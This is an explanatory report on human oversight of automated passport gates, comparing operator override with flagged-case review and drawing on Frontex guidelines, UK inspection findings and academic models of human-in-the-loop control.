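# Human oversight of automated border control: operator override and flagged-case review

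## How an automated border gate works and which officers stand behind it

Automated border control uses self-service machines for the passport check that a border officer would otherwise make at a desk. The usual European definition comes from *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), which Frontex, the EU's border agency, drew up with national border forces. Under that definition, the system authenticates a travel document, checks that the traveller is its rightful holder, queries border records and applies preset rules on whether the person may cross. Travellers know the system by its eGate, a barrier with one or two doors that opens when all the checks succeed.

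Travellers usually pass through an automated gate without an officer making any decision. Officers oversee the gates in two main ways. In operator override, an officer watches travellers as they pass through and can reverse the machine's result. In flagged-case review, an officer sees only the travellers whom the system has turned away or flagged. How well either method works depends on what the machine checks, where in the process it can go wrong, and which officers are present when it does.

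### From the passport reader to the door

An ePassport has a chip that holds the printed details and a digital photograph of the holder. The traveller puts the photo page into the reader, which checks the page's optical security features and reads its machine-readable text. The reader uses that text to compute a key that unlocks the chip, so in practice the page has to lie open in front of the reader before the chip can be read.

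The system must then establish that the chip is genuine. Passive authentication traces the digital signature on the data back to a certificate of the issuing country, which shows that nobody has altered the data since it was signed. A copy of the data on another chip would also pass this test. Active authentication detects such copies by sending the chip a challenge that only the original can answer, but it works only if the chip has enough processing power to respond.

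Most refusals at this step probably have ordinary causes. The British government's *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated on 3 November 2026, lists common reasons, including travellers leaving the passport in its cover, not pushing the page fully in or not pressing down firmly, and passports too worn or damaged for the gate to read. Some travellers' passports have no chip. A forged or altered chip should also fail here. Some genuine passports have production errors, sometimes in large batches that the issuing country cannot practically recall. Frontex describes signed "defect lists" that authorities use to handle these passports.

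The gate then takes a live photograph. The camera needs a clear view, so the attempt can end if the traveller wears a hat, headphones, glasses or a mask, or looks away too early. Some gates also check that a living person is in front of the camera and that only one person has entered. Frontex recommended both checks in 2015, but only as things a system "may benefit" from, so some gates may not have them.

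The system now compares the live photograph with the one on the chip. This is called verification, because it checks one face against one claimed identity. The software gives the two images a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold that someone chose in advance, the system registers a match. If it is below, the gate stays shut. When Frontex wrote, France and Hungary relied on fingerprints for verification, and Spain, Estonia and Bulgaria used them alongside the face.

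The system can make two kinds of error. In a false accept, it takes an impostor for the rightful holder of the document. In a false reject, it fails to recognise the rightful holder, perhaps because she has aged or changed her appearance since the passport photo. With the same software, raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, and lowering it does the opposite. An officer can correct a false reject because the traveller is sent to one, whereas a false accept opens the gate to the impostor.

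Frontex defines the false accept rate as the share of impostors' attempts that are wrongly accepted, and the false reject rate as the share of rightful holders' attempts that are wrongly rejected. Both rates leave out cases that occur at real gates. The false accept rate normally assumes that impostors make no effort to match the photograph, so it omits those who have altered their looks. The false reject rate normally excludes cases where the camera never got a usable image, even though the gate stays closed to those travellers too.

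A correct face match shows only that the passport belongs to the person holding it, so the system must also check border records. In the Schengen area, a group of European countries without controls at their shared borders, these records include the Schengen Information System, a joint database of alerts on people and property. In Britain the check also covers immigration status, and a visitor may need an Electronic Travel Authorisation (permission obtained before travel) or an eVisa. A database hit or a missing permission stops the traveller even if her passport is valid and her face matches it.

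The records that the gates check can be wrong. After visiting Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023, Britain's chief inspector of borders reported in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) that many referrals stemmed from old applications for permission to remain in the country, particularly by EU nationals. Some of these people had since received permission, but out-of-date entries on Home Office systems were still stopping them. In these cases the gate applies its rules correctly to bad data, so a better camera would not prevent the referral.

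The UK government sets out who may use a gate in its *Guide to faster travel through the UK border*. A user must normally have a biometric passport and be at least eight years old and 120 cm tall, and anyone under 18 needs an accompanying adult. British and Irish citizens qualify. So do nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and members of a registered traveller scheme, if they have valid immigration status. Travellers cannot use national identity cards at the gates. Officers may stop a family to establish how a child is related to the adults.

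These rules cover only the cases someone has built into them. Certain creative workers on short assignments must have an officer stamp their passport on arrival, and the same guide tells those who "use the eGates by mistake" to find an officer before they leave the port. So a traveller can pass every check and be let through the gate even though the law requires an officer to handle their case.

If all the checks succeed, the door opens, and the equipment then has to make sure that nobody follows the traveller through. Many gates do this with two doors and a space between them. The order and location of the checks vary. In some designs, the system checks the document and the traveller's eligibility at the first door and the face only at the second. In others, the traveller completes the checks at a kiosk and crosses at a separate gate.

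If any check fails or the gate has a fault, an officer must check the passenger manually at a referrals desk, according to a letter to passengers from Border Force, the British agency that runs the gates. Passengers may never learn which step stopped them, because the agency reserves the right to withhold details on national security grounds.

### Three officers around the gate

Neal describes three British roles, and the easiest way to keep them apart is by when each officer meets the traveller.

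The first officer is the roving officer, who watches the queue before the gates. The role exists mainly to safeguard people, above all children, but the officer can pick out a person of any age who may merit further examination. This officer can stop someone the machine would have cleared, such as a frightened teenager with a valid passport and a matching face.

The monitoring officer supervises a group of gates at once from a screen, through all stages of their operation, and has "some capability to intervene". This officer carries out operator overrides.

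The referrals officer reviews flagged cases at a desk, dealing face to face with travellers the gates have not accepted. The officer questions them, observes their behaviour and has equipment for detecting impostors.

None of the three officers is assigned to examine a traveller after the door has opened for her, so the referrals officer will not see anything that the roving and monitoring officers miss before then.

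Frontex divides the work differently, and its terms only roughly match the British ones. Its "operator" is the officer who remotely monitors and controls the system. Like the British monitoring officer, the operator reacts to notifications, decides on exceptions and calls in colleagues for further checks. But the operator also watches people in the queue for suspicious behaviour, which is the roving officer's job in Britain. A country that follows the Frontex model exactly could therefore have one person watching both the screen and the queue.

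Frontex's "assisting personnel" are border guards who handle exceptions at the gates, help travellers and redirect them where necessary. The referrals officer is the nearest British equivalent, though the match is again loose. Under the Frontex scheme, a traveller whom the gate rejects goes to manual control, where a different guard may examine her. In Britain, the referrals officer examines her.

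Frontex uses a separate term, "customer service personnel", for airport staff who show people how to use the gates. In practice the roles overlap. At all three airports, Neal's inspectors saw officers, often roving ones, distracted from their work at the gates by queues and routine passenger queries. At Luton, aircrew, airport staff and passengers with special assistance were also passing the referrals desks.

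On one point Frontex leaves no room for local variation: there must be no "cold lines", its term for gates that nobody supervises.

### Gates that search many faces

At the gates described so far, the traveller presents a passport to tell the system who she claims to be. Since 6 October 2026, Britain has been introducing gates that work without this step. *Great Britain*, in the St Kitts Nevis Observer, appears to reproduce the Home Office's announcement. A camera photographs the passenger, the system checks the image "against verified immigration, travel and passport information", and the gate opens.

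That wording could describe either a comparison with one expected record or a search through many. UKNIP's *Brits to use facial recognition instead of scanning passports* quotes a more specific explanation from Phil Douglas, the head of Border Force. He said that because the agency knows who is due to arrive, it can load a gallery of those people, which makes the comparison "a one in tens of thousands check" instead of one in 60 million. The contactless gate therefore performs identification, which means it searches for a face among many records.

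The evidence for this is an official's remark in the press, which is thin support for a claim about a national border system. Accounts also differ on how the gallery is filled. According to UKNIP, airlines provide the passport photographs. Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics move beyond traveler passport checks in UK, India*, which draws on *The Times*, says that airlines send daily passenger lists and that those passengers' passport photos are then added to the database. The second version seems more likely, since the state already holds the photographs of its own passport holders. Neither account gives the threshold or the gallery's exact size.

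The change affects the errors defined above. At a conventional gate, an impostor has to resemble the rightful holder of the passport he presents. In a search, a resemblance to anyone in the gallery could produce a wrong match, so each added face increases the chance of one. The gate also usually no longer examines a passport, so it does not authenticate the chip and the system relies on its stored records.

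If the search fails to recognise a traveller, they get a second automated check by putting their passport on the reader, as at a conventional gate. They go to an officer only if that also fails. This should reduce the number of false rejects sent to the referrals desk. It doesn't catch wrong matches, because in those cases the gate has already opened without a request for the passport.

Dubai airport's Smart Gates check passports at registration instead of at every crossing. According to Newswav's *Digital IDs are nothing new*, a new arrival first registers at a touchpoint that reads the passport chip, so every user's passport has been read at least once. After that, the traveller can walk through by looking at a green light, on later visits as well.

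### How far the gates have spread

The Home Office told Parliament on 4 June that Britain had 293 eGates in operation (UK Parliament, 2026), the same figure Neal gave for 2023. The range of people who may use them has grown. The minimum age was 12 at the time of his inspection, and the government lowered it to eight on 8 July 2026. *8 and 9-year-olds now eligible to use eGates* (2026) estimates that this will make 1.5 million more children eligible over the following year.

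The contactless system goes into the existing gates. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless EGates* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists 13 airports due to have it by early 2027. East Midlands was the first. Later in October, Biometric Update's *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates* reported that Birmingham would be next, with 11 more to follow. The Home Office began with British citizens only. The government's November guide describes contactless travel as available to all eligible nationalities at participating airports, but doesn't make clear whether this wider access has begun. The Home Office claims that the new check is up to 25% faster than using a passport at the gate. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* covers an earlier three-week trial using existing gates at Manchester Airport.

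In the EU, the larger change is the Entry/Exit System, a shared database that records when non-EU visitors cross the external border and stores their facial images and fingerprints. It has officially been fully operational since 10 April 2026. In November 2026, however, nine of the 27 member states, including France, had still not finished the rollout, according to LB.ua's *Guardian* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a report in the British newspaper.

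The system affects who can use an eGate, because visitors have to register before the gate has a record to check. TravelWires' *Brussels Airport to expand border control as EES delays persist* reported in October that the airport's automated gates at arrivals were open only to certain nationalities and to passengers already in the database. Some travellers who had used the gates before were back in the manual queue. The airport has installed 60 kiosks for advance registration, but technical problems at government suppliers have delayed the function that would let eligible visitors from some non-European countries go on to the gates.

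Getlink, which operates the Channel Tunnel, wants drivers and passengers to give their fingerprints and facial images from inside the car. It has installed 120 kiosks at each end of the tunnel, but the link to the French border system was not yet working in November. Earlier plans required police officers to be present when a traveller registered for the first time. The European Commission and the French authorities have now agreed to a two-year trial in which, LB.ua reports, officers will supervise the checks through cameras.

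## The kinds of human oversight and how they differ

The officers who will supervise the Channel Tunnel checks through cameras might approve each traveller before the barrier lifts, watch the traffic and step in when something looks wrong, or wait for the system to send them a problem. People would call all three human oversight, but each misses different errors.

Border forces use roughly five arrangements of human oversight. This grouping is based on what they do in practice and is not an established classification. Researchers tend to use three categories, whose boundaries don't match those of the five.

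### Five arrangements

At a traditional desk, an officer decides every case, with software as an aid at most. Most British desks have a camera with facial recognition software, called Imposter Detection Equipment, which helps the officer judge whether the passport belongs to the person holding it. The officer can disregard the result or not use the camera at all. Neal's inspectors saw nobody use it at the three airports they visited, although under the procedures referrals officers were supposed to "actively consider" it. Neal suggested this may be because so many referrals came from faulty records rather than failed face matches.

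In operator override, the machine's result takes effect unless an officer watching the gates intervenes. The British Home Office's operating procedures, *E-passport gates* (2019), state that the monitoring officer is not a "machine minder" and "can and should override the system" when necessary. The officer may stop passengers whom the gate has accepted. Countries differ on whether the officer can also admit someone the gate has rejected. Frontex notes that some systems let the officer accept a passenger who has failed facial recognition. The British procedures mention discretion after a failed face match, but the Home Office redacted much of the surrounding passage before release.

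In flagged-case review, the travellers whom the gate has turned away or marked cannot cross until an officer decides.

Officers also take over when the gates break down. Frontex recommends that they open one or two gates and check passengers by hand at the supervision station or, if that is impossible, close the gates and use the ordinary desks.

Finally, someone can check samples or logs afterwards. British monitoring officers keep an incident log of malfunctions, error messages, unexpected rejections and people who follow others through a gate. A manager might use the log to get a faulty gate repaired or a bad setting changed, but cannot use it to undo a crossing.

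| Arrangement | Which travellers does an officer see? | When? | What can the officer change? | What happens if the officer does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides with machine advice | All of them | Before the crossing | The whole decision | The traveller waits at the desk |
| Operator override | In principle all, on a screen covering several gates | During the passage and just after it | Can stop an accepted traveller and, in some systems, admit a rejected one | The machine's result stands |
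| Flagged-case review | Only those the gate has turned away or marked | After the machine's result, before the crossing | Can admit the traveller, investigate further or refuse entry | The traveller stays held |
| Takeover after a breakdown | Everyone who arrives while the gates are down | From the failure until the repair | The whole decision | If the gate failed shut, travellers wait; if it failed open, they can walk through |
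| Checking afterwards | A sample, or only entries in a log | After the crossing | Settings, records and instructions for future cases | The crossing stands and the error can recur |

A gate can fail open. At Stansted, Neal's inspectors saw a gate's exit doors stick open, and a monitoring officer had to leave their station to intercept the passenger.

### What happens if the officer does nothing

Operator override and flagged-case review can look much the same to a passenger, since in both the gates run by themselves with officers nearby. They differ in what happens when an officer's attention lapses, as the last column of the table shows. Under override, everyone the gate accepts during the lapse goes through, including any impostor. Under flagged-case review, the people at the referrals desk wait, so the lapse causes a delay rather than a security failure.

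The difference between override and flagged-case review concerns travellers whom the gate has accepted. Under override, an officer had the chance to stop them and let the result stand by not acting, whereas under flagged-case review no officer was ever given their case. A traveller whom the gate has rejected cannot pass under either arrangement until an officer acts.

The kind of oversight also affects how easily anyone can tell that it has failed. A held traveller complains and the queue behind her grows, whereas an impostor who has just walked through has good reason to keep quiet. Flagged-case review also requires a decision about each flagged traveller, which a supervisor could later examine. Under override, an officer who looked closely and agreed with the gate may leave no record, just like one who was looking elsewhere.

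### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation usually sort oversight by where the human stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, reaches a result and acts on it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual terms. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, while a human on the loop supervises it and intervenes only when necessary. With humans out of the loop, the system runs without their direct intervention.

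In this scheme, an officer who decides every case is in the loop, and one who reads the logs the following week is out of the loop for that crossing. "On the loop" is harder to apply. It means supervising and intervening only when necessary, which describes operator override but could equally describe the officer who handles referrals or the one who takes over when the gates fail. The label therefore covers both override, where a traveller is admitted if the officer does nothing, and referral, where she is held until the officer acts.

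The referrals officer could instead count as in the loop, because nobody she examines crosses without her decision. By that definition, the gate has a human in the loop only for the travellers it turns away, so a border force could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop even if no officer looked at the great majority of passengers.

Some definitions are broader still. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, define the term as a design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration "at strategic points", which all five arrangements could arguably satisfy. It is more useful here to ask, as they go on to do, what options the human has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time and what accountability comes with her decision. For border gates, it would also be useful to ask which cases reach her at all and what happens if she does nothing.

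Chiodo and colleagues also list "human in command", meaning the people who determine how a system works at a high level. At a border, these would include whoever sets the face-matching threshold. That person influences every traveller's result without seeing any travellers.

### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a finer scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model separates four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The scale for decisions runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the computer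 acts alone and ignores the human.

The middle levels of this scale differ in what happens if the human does nothing. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. A desk with machine advice is at about level 4, where the computer suggests one course of action and the human decides whether to follow it. Operator override is at about level 6, or at level 7 (the computer acts and then informs the human) if the officer can intervene only after the door has opened.

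The level of automation in flagged-case review depends on whether the system accepts the traveller. For accepted travellers it resembles level 9, where the computer informs the human only if its own rules call for it. For rejected travellers it drops to level 4 or lower, because the machine acquires and analyses the information but an officer selects the action. Averaging the two levels would misdescribe both cases. It is also hard to assign a single level when the system breaks down, since officers may go from supervising a highly automated process to doing most of it by hand within minutes.

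It is also uncertain how well such scales predict behaviour. In a reply to the automation researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that existing models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They find the gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating. If they are right, we can infer from a gate's level 6 rating who has the power to act, but not much about how carefully anyone is watching.

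### A formal version of the distinction

Chiodo and colleagues try to make the loop terms precise using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. They model oversight as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source called the oracle a question, and continue with the answer. The human is the oracle. If T is the program and f is the function that gives the human's answers, the result is whatever T computes using f.

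What matters is whether the program asks any "real queries". A query is real if the computation forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. In other words, the answer has to be able to make a difference to the result. The power to stop the machine without any output doesn't count. This gives three setups:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real queries. It computes a total function, so the input alone fixes the output, and the human can only halt the process.
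- In endpoint action, the machine asks exactly one real query and gives the answer as its output. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- In involved interaction, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

A route planner, for example, can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a series of questions in which each answer affects what comes next.

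An officer whose only power is to stop the gate is doing trivial monitoring. "Trivial" refers to her effect on the computation, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role. They also show how it can fail, using the example of an Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while in self-driving mode. The driver could brake or take the wheel at any time, but was looking down, and the car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact. A monitoring officer has even less help with a false accept, because the system has registered a match and so would not warn her.

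If the officer can also admit a rejected traveller or send an accepted one for examination, she can change the result, so her intervention is a real query even though the machine did not request it. Chiodo and colleagues count uninvited interventions as queries because what prompted them makes no difference to the computation, though they add that it does matter when judging safety. It matters a lot at a border. The formal scheme can give the same label to the referrals officer's and the monitoring officer's interventions, but the referrals officer receives a case that someone or something has already picked out, while the monitoring officer has to notice for herself that there is anything to decide.

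A case from Melbourne Cricket Ground shows a further problem. Scanners there flagged people who might be carrying weapons, and staff then searched them by hand, which Chiodo and colleagues class as endpoint action. In April 2025 two men, later convicted, brought firearms into the stadium. The scanners had flagged them, but nobody had checked them with a handheld metal detector.

Endpoint action, strictly read, requires the machine to query a human every time, but these scanners called for a search only when they flagged someone. No human made a decision about anyone else, as with travellers whom an eGate accepts. The flag also evidently failed to hold the two men, who got in without the search, whereas an eGate's door would have stayed shut. Flagged-case review is therefore safe against inaction only if something physically holds the person, which the term "endpoint action" doesn't specify.

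A setup can also change category without any change to the equipment. A desk officer who admits everyone the face camera accepts and refuses everyone it rejects formally has the final say, but she is applying a fixed rule that a machine could apply just as well. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as slipping back to trivial monitoring. Their example is SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Lenders made the final decision on each loan but relied so heavily on its scores that the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

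### One traveller and two errors

A false reject occurs when the software fails to match a traveller to the photograph in her own passport, and a false accept when it matches her to the photograph in someone else's, such as her sister's.

If an officer decides every case, Marta sees an officer on both trips. In March the officer can question her, look at the passport and admit her despite the failed match. In June the officer has a chance to notice that the photograph shows someone else, although the software's match may make the officer less likely to look carefully.

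Under operator override, the gate stays shut in March. The monitoring officer sees the failure on her screen and can let Marta through if the system allows it. If the officer does nothing, Marta remains outside. In June the gate opens, and the officer has only until Marta walks away to compare the faces and stop her.

Flagged-case review works well in March because the gate sends Marta to an officer who can correct the mistake. In June, the gate raises no flag, so Marta never reaches the referrals desk and no officer there can catch her, however skilled.

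Having officers take over when the gates break down doesn't help with either error, because a gate that misjudges a face still appears to be working. If the gates were down when Marta arrived, an officer would check her by hand and could be right or wrong independently of the software.

Checking afterwards comes too late to affect either trip. A high number of failed matches in March might lead someone to adjust the threshold or the lighting. A reviewer could discover what happened in June only if Marta's case were in the sample and both images were available. Frontex allows temporary storage of live facial images for quality assurance, but wants their storage and use to be very limited. Deleting the images protects travellers' privacy but also removes the best evidence of a false accept.

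### How British airports combine the arrangements

Real borders use several of these arrangements at once, and in Britain a single officer's role can contain more than one kind of oversight.

Under the 2019 procedures, the monitoring officer usually rejects a suspicious passenger so that the referrals officer can examine them, rather than settling the case herself. Her override turns an accepted passenger into a flagged case, and the passenger is then held until an officer acts. If the hall is too busy for her to deal with the passenger and keep watching the gates, the passenger has to wait for the referrals officer. She also responds to malfunctions and keeps the incident log, so she has a part in takeover and in later checking.

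If the referrals officer uses the face-matching camera at her desk, she decides with machine advice. The Home Office tells her to examine all referrals "with special care" and to bear in mind why the gate rejected the passenger. The monitoring officer is supposed to pass on the failed checks and any concerns. The roving officer doesn't fit any row of the table, because she can pick someone out of the queue before there is a machine result to review.

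Not every site has all of these roles. The procedures forbid opening the gates without both a monitoring officer and a referrals officer, but only where local arrangements require both. The system also won't run unless an authorised user has logged in to the monitoring terminal, but this doesn't ensure that the user is watching.

Later checking seems to have been the weakest part when Neal inspected. The computer system showed referrals officers a code explaining each rejection, but did not record the codes in a form that managers could analyse. Local teams received a weekly report with little more than the number of passengers who had used the gates and the number referred. Until the system changed in 2021, they had also received figures for each gate and a breakdown of the reasons for referral, including failed face checks and unreadable documents. The Home Office responded to the inspection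 that it expected better management information to help it improve the gate areas.

The different kinds of oversight also depend on the same people. *An inspection of juxtaposed controls*, which covers the British border posts in France and Belgium, lists examining identity documents, monitoring the gates and acting as roving officer among the duties of a single grade of officer. An officer busy with one kind of oversight may be unavailable for another. At Stansted, Neal's inspectors found that monitoring officers had to log faults and try to restart the gates, which distracted them from watching passengers.

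## Operator override: one officer watching several gates

Once a gate has accepted an impostor, the monitoring officer is the only person in the arrivals hall whose job is to stop him. She gets no warning and has other gates to watch. Her chances of stopping him depend largely on practical matters such as what her screen shows, how many travellers pass each minute and how long she has been watching.

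### The monitoring station

The monitoring station is a desk near the gates with one or two screens. Frontex accepts several positions for it, including beside the gates or on a raised platform, but recommends putting it behind the gates so that officers can use it as a passport booth when the gates are out of service. The officer should also be able to see the travellers, directly or on CCTV, because she also judges from their actions and body language who needs a closer check.

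The information on the officer's screen varies between systems. *Recommendations for future ABC installations* (Toivonen and Kojo, eds., 2017) describes the screen built for FastPass, an EU research project that tried out gates at Vienna airport, the port of Piraeus and a Romanian land crossing. It showed the officer an image of the passport's data page, the passport photo, live face images and a view from a surveillance camera. It also showed the results of background checks and whether the gate had detected more than one person. The officer could view several gates together or open the details of one.

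The screen showed only yes or no for the face match, without the similarity score, so the officer couldn't distinguish a traveller whose score was far above the threshold from one whose score had barely reached it. The second would usually deserve a longer look. FastPass built demonstrators, so officers at any particular airport today may see something different.

Frontex also requires the station to alert the officer when a minor is using a gate, and recommends an alert when two people try to pass together. Other events that may need the officer include a database hit, an unreadable chip, a missing security feature and a failed face match. For a trivial problem, such as a passport placed on the reader the wrong way round, the officer may only need to tell the traveller over a loudspeaker. Toivonen and Kojo recommend that the screen separate messages about such problems from those that require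 action.

A false accept triggers none of these alerts if the other checks also succeed. The officer can catch one only by comparing the two photographs on her own initiative or noticing something odd about the person. Suppliers nevertheless promote alerts as the centre of the job. IDEMIA Public Security's *BORDERGUARD Supervisor* (2025), a brochure for monitoring software, advertises an overview that lets guards "focus on alerts and exception management". An officer who works entirely in this way is in effect doing flagged-case review from the monitoring desk. She can still stop an accepted traveller, but she'll rarely have a reason to.

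### Stopping a traveller and letting one through

The FastPass screen had one button for accepting a traveller and another for sending her to manual control, so the officer could override the system in either direction. The officer could also open the doors by hand in an emergency. Wrongly sending a traveller to manual control is much easier to correct than wrongly accepting her.

The officer doesn't need to be certain to stop someone the gate has accepted, because the referrals officer can correct a mistake and an honest traveller loses only some time. The difficulty is noticing a reason to stop someone.

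Admitting someone the gate has rejected is easier in one respect, because the failed check has already drawn the officer's attention to the case. But if she mistakenly admits an impostor the gate had rejected, there is nobody after her to correct the error. She may also be deciding from images on a screen, whereas a referrals officer has the passport in hand and can ask questions. When the hall is busy, she is probably somewhat tempted to be lenient, because a rejected traveller holds up a gate and she can clear it by pressing a button.

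Frontex leaves the decision after a failed face match to the operator, who may send the traveller for a manual identity check. Some countries' systems let the officer admit the traveller directly, but Frontex doesn't name them. For database hits, Toivonen and Kojo want the officer at the screen to be able to make the final decision on automated entry, while Frontex advises sending the traveller to a second-line check, a more thorough examination away from the gates, whenever a hit requires intervention. Frontex's rule seems safer, since somebody will usually have to read the record and talk to the person, which is hard to do while watching several other gates.

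A supervisor can review an officer's decision to admit someone only if the system has recorded enough about it. Germany has a standard format for logging part of this information during operation. It comes with TR-03135, a guideline on checking travel documents by machine that the federal office for information security wrote with the federal police and the federal criminal police office (BSI, 2023). The guideline is about whether the document is authentic and valid, but someone reviewing an override would need other information, including who made it, what the officer saw and why she disagreed with the machine. It is unclear whether officers at EasyPASS, the German gate system, can admit a traveller after a failed face match, or what record they leave if they do.

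Frontex lets each border authority define what its system logs, and recommends keeping as little data as possible for statistics, in anonymous form. An authority could therefore know how often its officers overrode the gates but be unable to tell whether those overrides were correct.

### How many gates one officer can watch

In field tests on arriving passengers, Frontex observed that one border guard could typically supervise three to ten gates. Its 2015 guidance puts the maximum, based on experience, at seven gates on arrival and ten on departure. The guidance gives no detection rate for these limits, so we can't use it to compare how many impostors an officer would miss with seven gates and with three.

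Frontex found an average of five gates per officer among the countries it surveyed, and suggests that this could be considered the most effective number. This is a weak argument, because the average shows what border forces had settled on, presumably with both staff costs and security in mind.

Frontex doesn't treat the number of gates per officer as fixed. An officer can watch more gates when traffic is light, the face recognition works well, few travellers need manual checks and the officer is well trained. One country gave its officers fewer gates at peak hours and more at quiet times, which seems a better use of staff than a constant ratio. Frontex also lets authorities adjust the number once the system has proved reliable, but officers mostly judge reliability by how often something visibly goes wrong. With a low match threshold, a gate would reject few travellers and its officer would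 see few problems, but it could also let more impostors through.

These figures are now 11 years old. A companion volume, Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control Systems* (2015), was still on the agency's website in July 2026. Current products allow ratios above and below the old limits. IDEMIA Public Security sells one version of its software for supervising up to six gates at a time and a centralised version for supervising every gate in the field. The centralised version doesn't limit the number of gates per officer, because a border force could assign one officer to it or 20.

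### Less than three seconds per traveller

If n gates are in constant use and a passage takes T seconds, a traveller finishes every T/n seconds on average. As a rough estimate, with an assumed passage time of 20 seconds, a traveller finishes every 20/7 seconds, or about 2.9 seconds, when one officer watches seven gates. In a 30-minute stint, 630 travellers pass.

The table applies the same assumption to the ratios that Frontex published in 2015.

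| Country | Gates per officer | Seconds per traveller | Travellers in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 6.7 | 270 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 6.7 | 270 |
| Germany | 4–6 | 5.0–3.3 | 360–540 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4.0 | 450 |
| Spain | 6 | 3.3 | 540 |
| Portugal | 7 | 2.9 | 630 |
| Finland | 5–10 | 4.0–2.0 | 450–900 |

The passages overlap, so the officer doesn't have to look at travellers one after another, but she still has only 2.9 seconds of attention per person on average. If passages took 30 seconds, she would have 4.3 seconds. If the contactless check cut the assumed 20 seconds by the full 25% that the Home Office claims, an officer with seven gates would have 2.1 seconds per traveller, and 840 people would pass in half an hour.

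She can't spend all of this time comparing faces either. Suppose one traveller in 20 needs 30 seconds of her attention because of an alert, a question or a passport that won't scan. At seven gates, that is about 32 people in half an hour, and they take up nearly 16 of her 30 minutes. If carefully comparing two photographs takes five seconds, she has time to check about 170 of the 630 travellers, or a little over a quarter. These numbers are again only illustrative.

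The officer would choose that quarter by looking for people who seemed nervous or out of place, and if impostors tend to behave like that, she could catch more of them than the arithmetic suggests. A calm impostor who resembles the photograph would be more likely than average to get through. The officer also has less time to act than the length of a passage implies. Where the system checks the face last, she has no live photograph to compare until the traveller is almost through.

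The calculation describes a busy period. Between flights the gates may stand empty, and the officer is not short of time. Frontex recommends that a bank of gates under one officer should process at least as many travellers as a manual booth. When the gates are busy, an officer who meets this standard has no more time per traveller than a colleague at a booth, and must have less if the gates are to save staff.

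### Three British airports in May 2023

Frontex recommends that an operator watch a continuous flow of travellers for no more than 30 minutes. Operators and assisting personnel can swap tasks every 20 to 30 minutes, and an operator may continue for longer if the traffic is moderate or has natural pauses. The British procedures follow this recommendation but allow longer stints for operational reasons, up to one hour.

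Neal had already found in 2021 that officers were exceeding the recommended time, and he asked the Home Office to enforce the one-hour limit. The Home Office agreed in January 2022. By May 2023 it considered the matter closed because it had resent the instructions to managers and intended to monitor compliance. That month, officers at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted told Neal's inspectors that they regularly worked at the screen for more than an hour.

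At Stansted the inspectors observed stints of an hour and 45 minutes. Officers there said their rosters put them on the task for 90 minutes on average, so long stints were planned. At Luton managers often diverted the relieving officer to other work. One officer there reported spending almost two hours at the screen, and old deployment lists showed that stints of more than an hour were common. If seven gates were in constant use and each passage took the assumed 20 seconds, about 2,200 travellers would pass through in an hour and 45 minutes.

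Some officers may also have had more gates than Frontex advises. Luton had 15 gates and up to two monitoring officers, so each officer would have had seven or eight gates, or all 15 if only one was on duty. At Stansted the inspectors saw 30 gates open and three officers at the monitoring station. If those three were covering all the gates, each had ten, which is Frontex's maximum for departures, but these gates were for arrivals.

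The stations also had problems with visibility and communication. At Luton the desks stood behind and to one side of the gates, with a clear view of ten of them. The other five were at a right angle and out of sight, so the officers had to rely on the screen. Heathrow and Stansted had good views but poor communications. Neither of the monitoring officers the inspectors observed at Heathrow had a radio, so they shouted or waved to the roving officer, or waited for that officer to come over. This could distract them from the screen they were supposed to be watching. At Stansted the three officers shared one radio and called messages to each other within earshot of passengers. Everyone at Luton had a radio, and the inspectors thought this helped the officers work better.

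In one incident at Heathrow, a lack of equipment gave the monitoring officer extra work. There was an alert for a passenger at the referrals desk, and the referrals officer, who had no radio or desk telephone, had to leave the desk to deal with it. The monitoring officer used his own mobile phone to tell the control room. Eight minutes passed before a manager appeared. Another Heathrow officer, deployed to watch the queue, told the inspectors that the monitoring officer would be the one to spot unaccompanied children.

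The inspectors found that the monitoring officers understood their role and took it seriously, so lack of commitment doesn't seem to explain these problems. The inspectors spent one day at each airport, outside the school holidays, and didn't measure how many impostors or vulnerable travellers officers missed. Their findings are good evidence of working conditions but only indirect evidence of how well officers monitored the gates.

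The inspectors also saw an officer do the job well during their visit to Stansted. The exit doors of one gate stuck open, so a passenger could have walked out without any checks. A monitoring officer noticed at once, left the station and intercepted the passenger. The officer then asked another monitoring officer whether the system had properly cleared the last person to leave the gate. It had, and the passenger went on.

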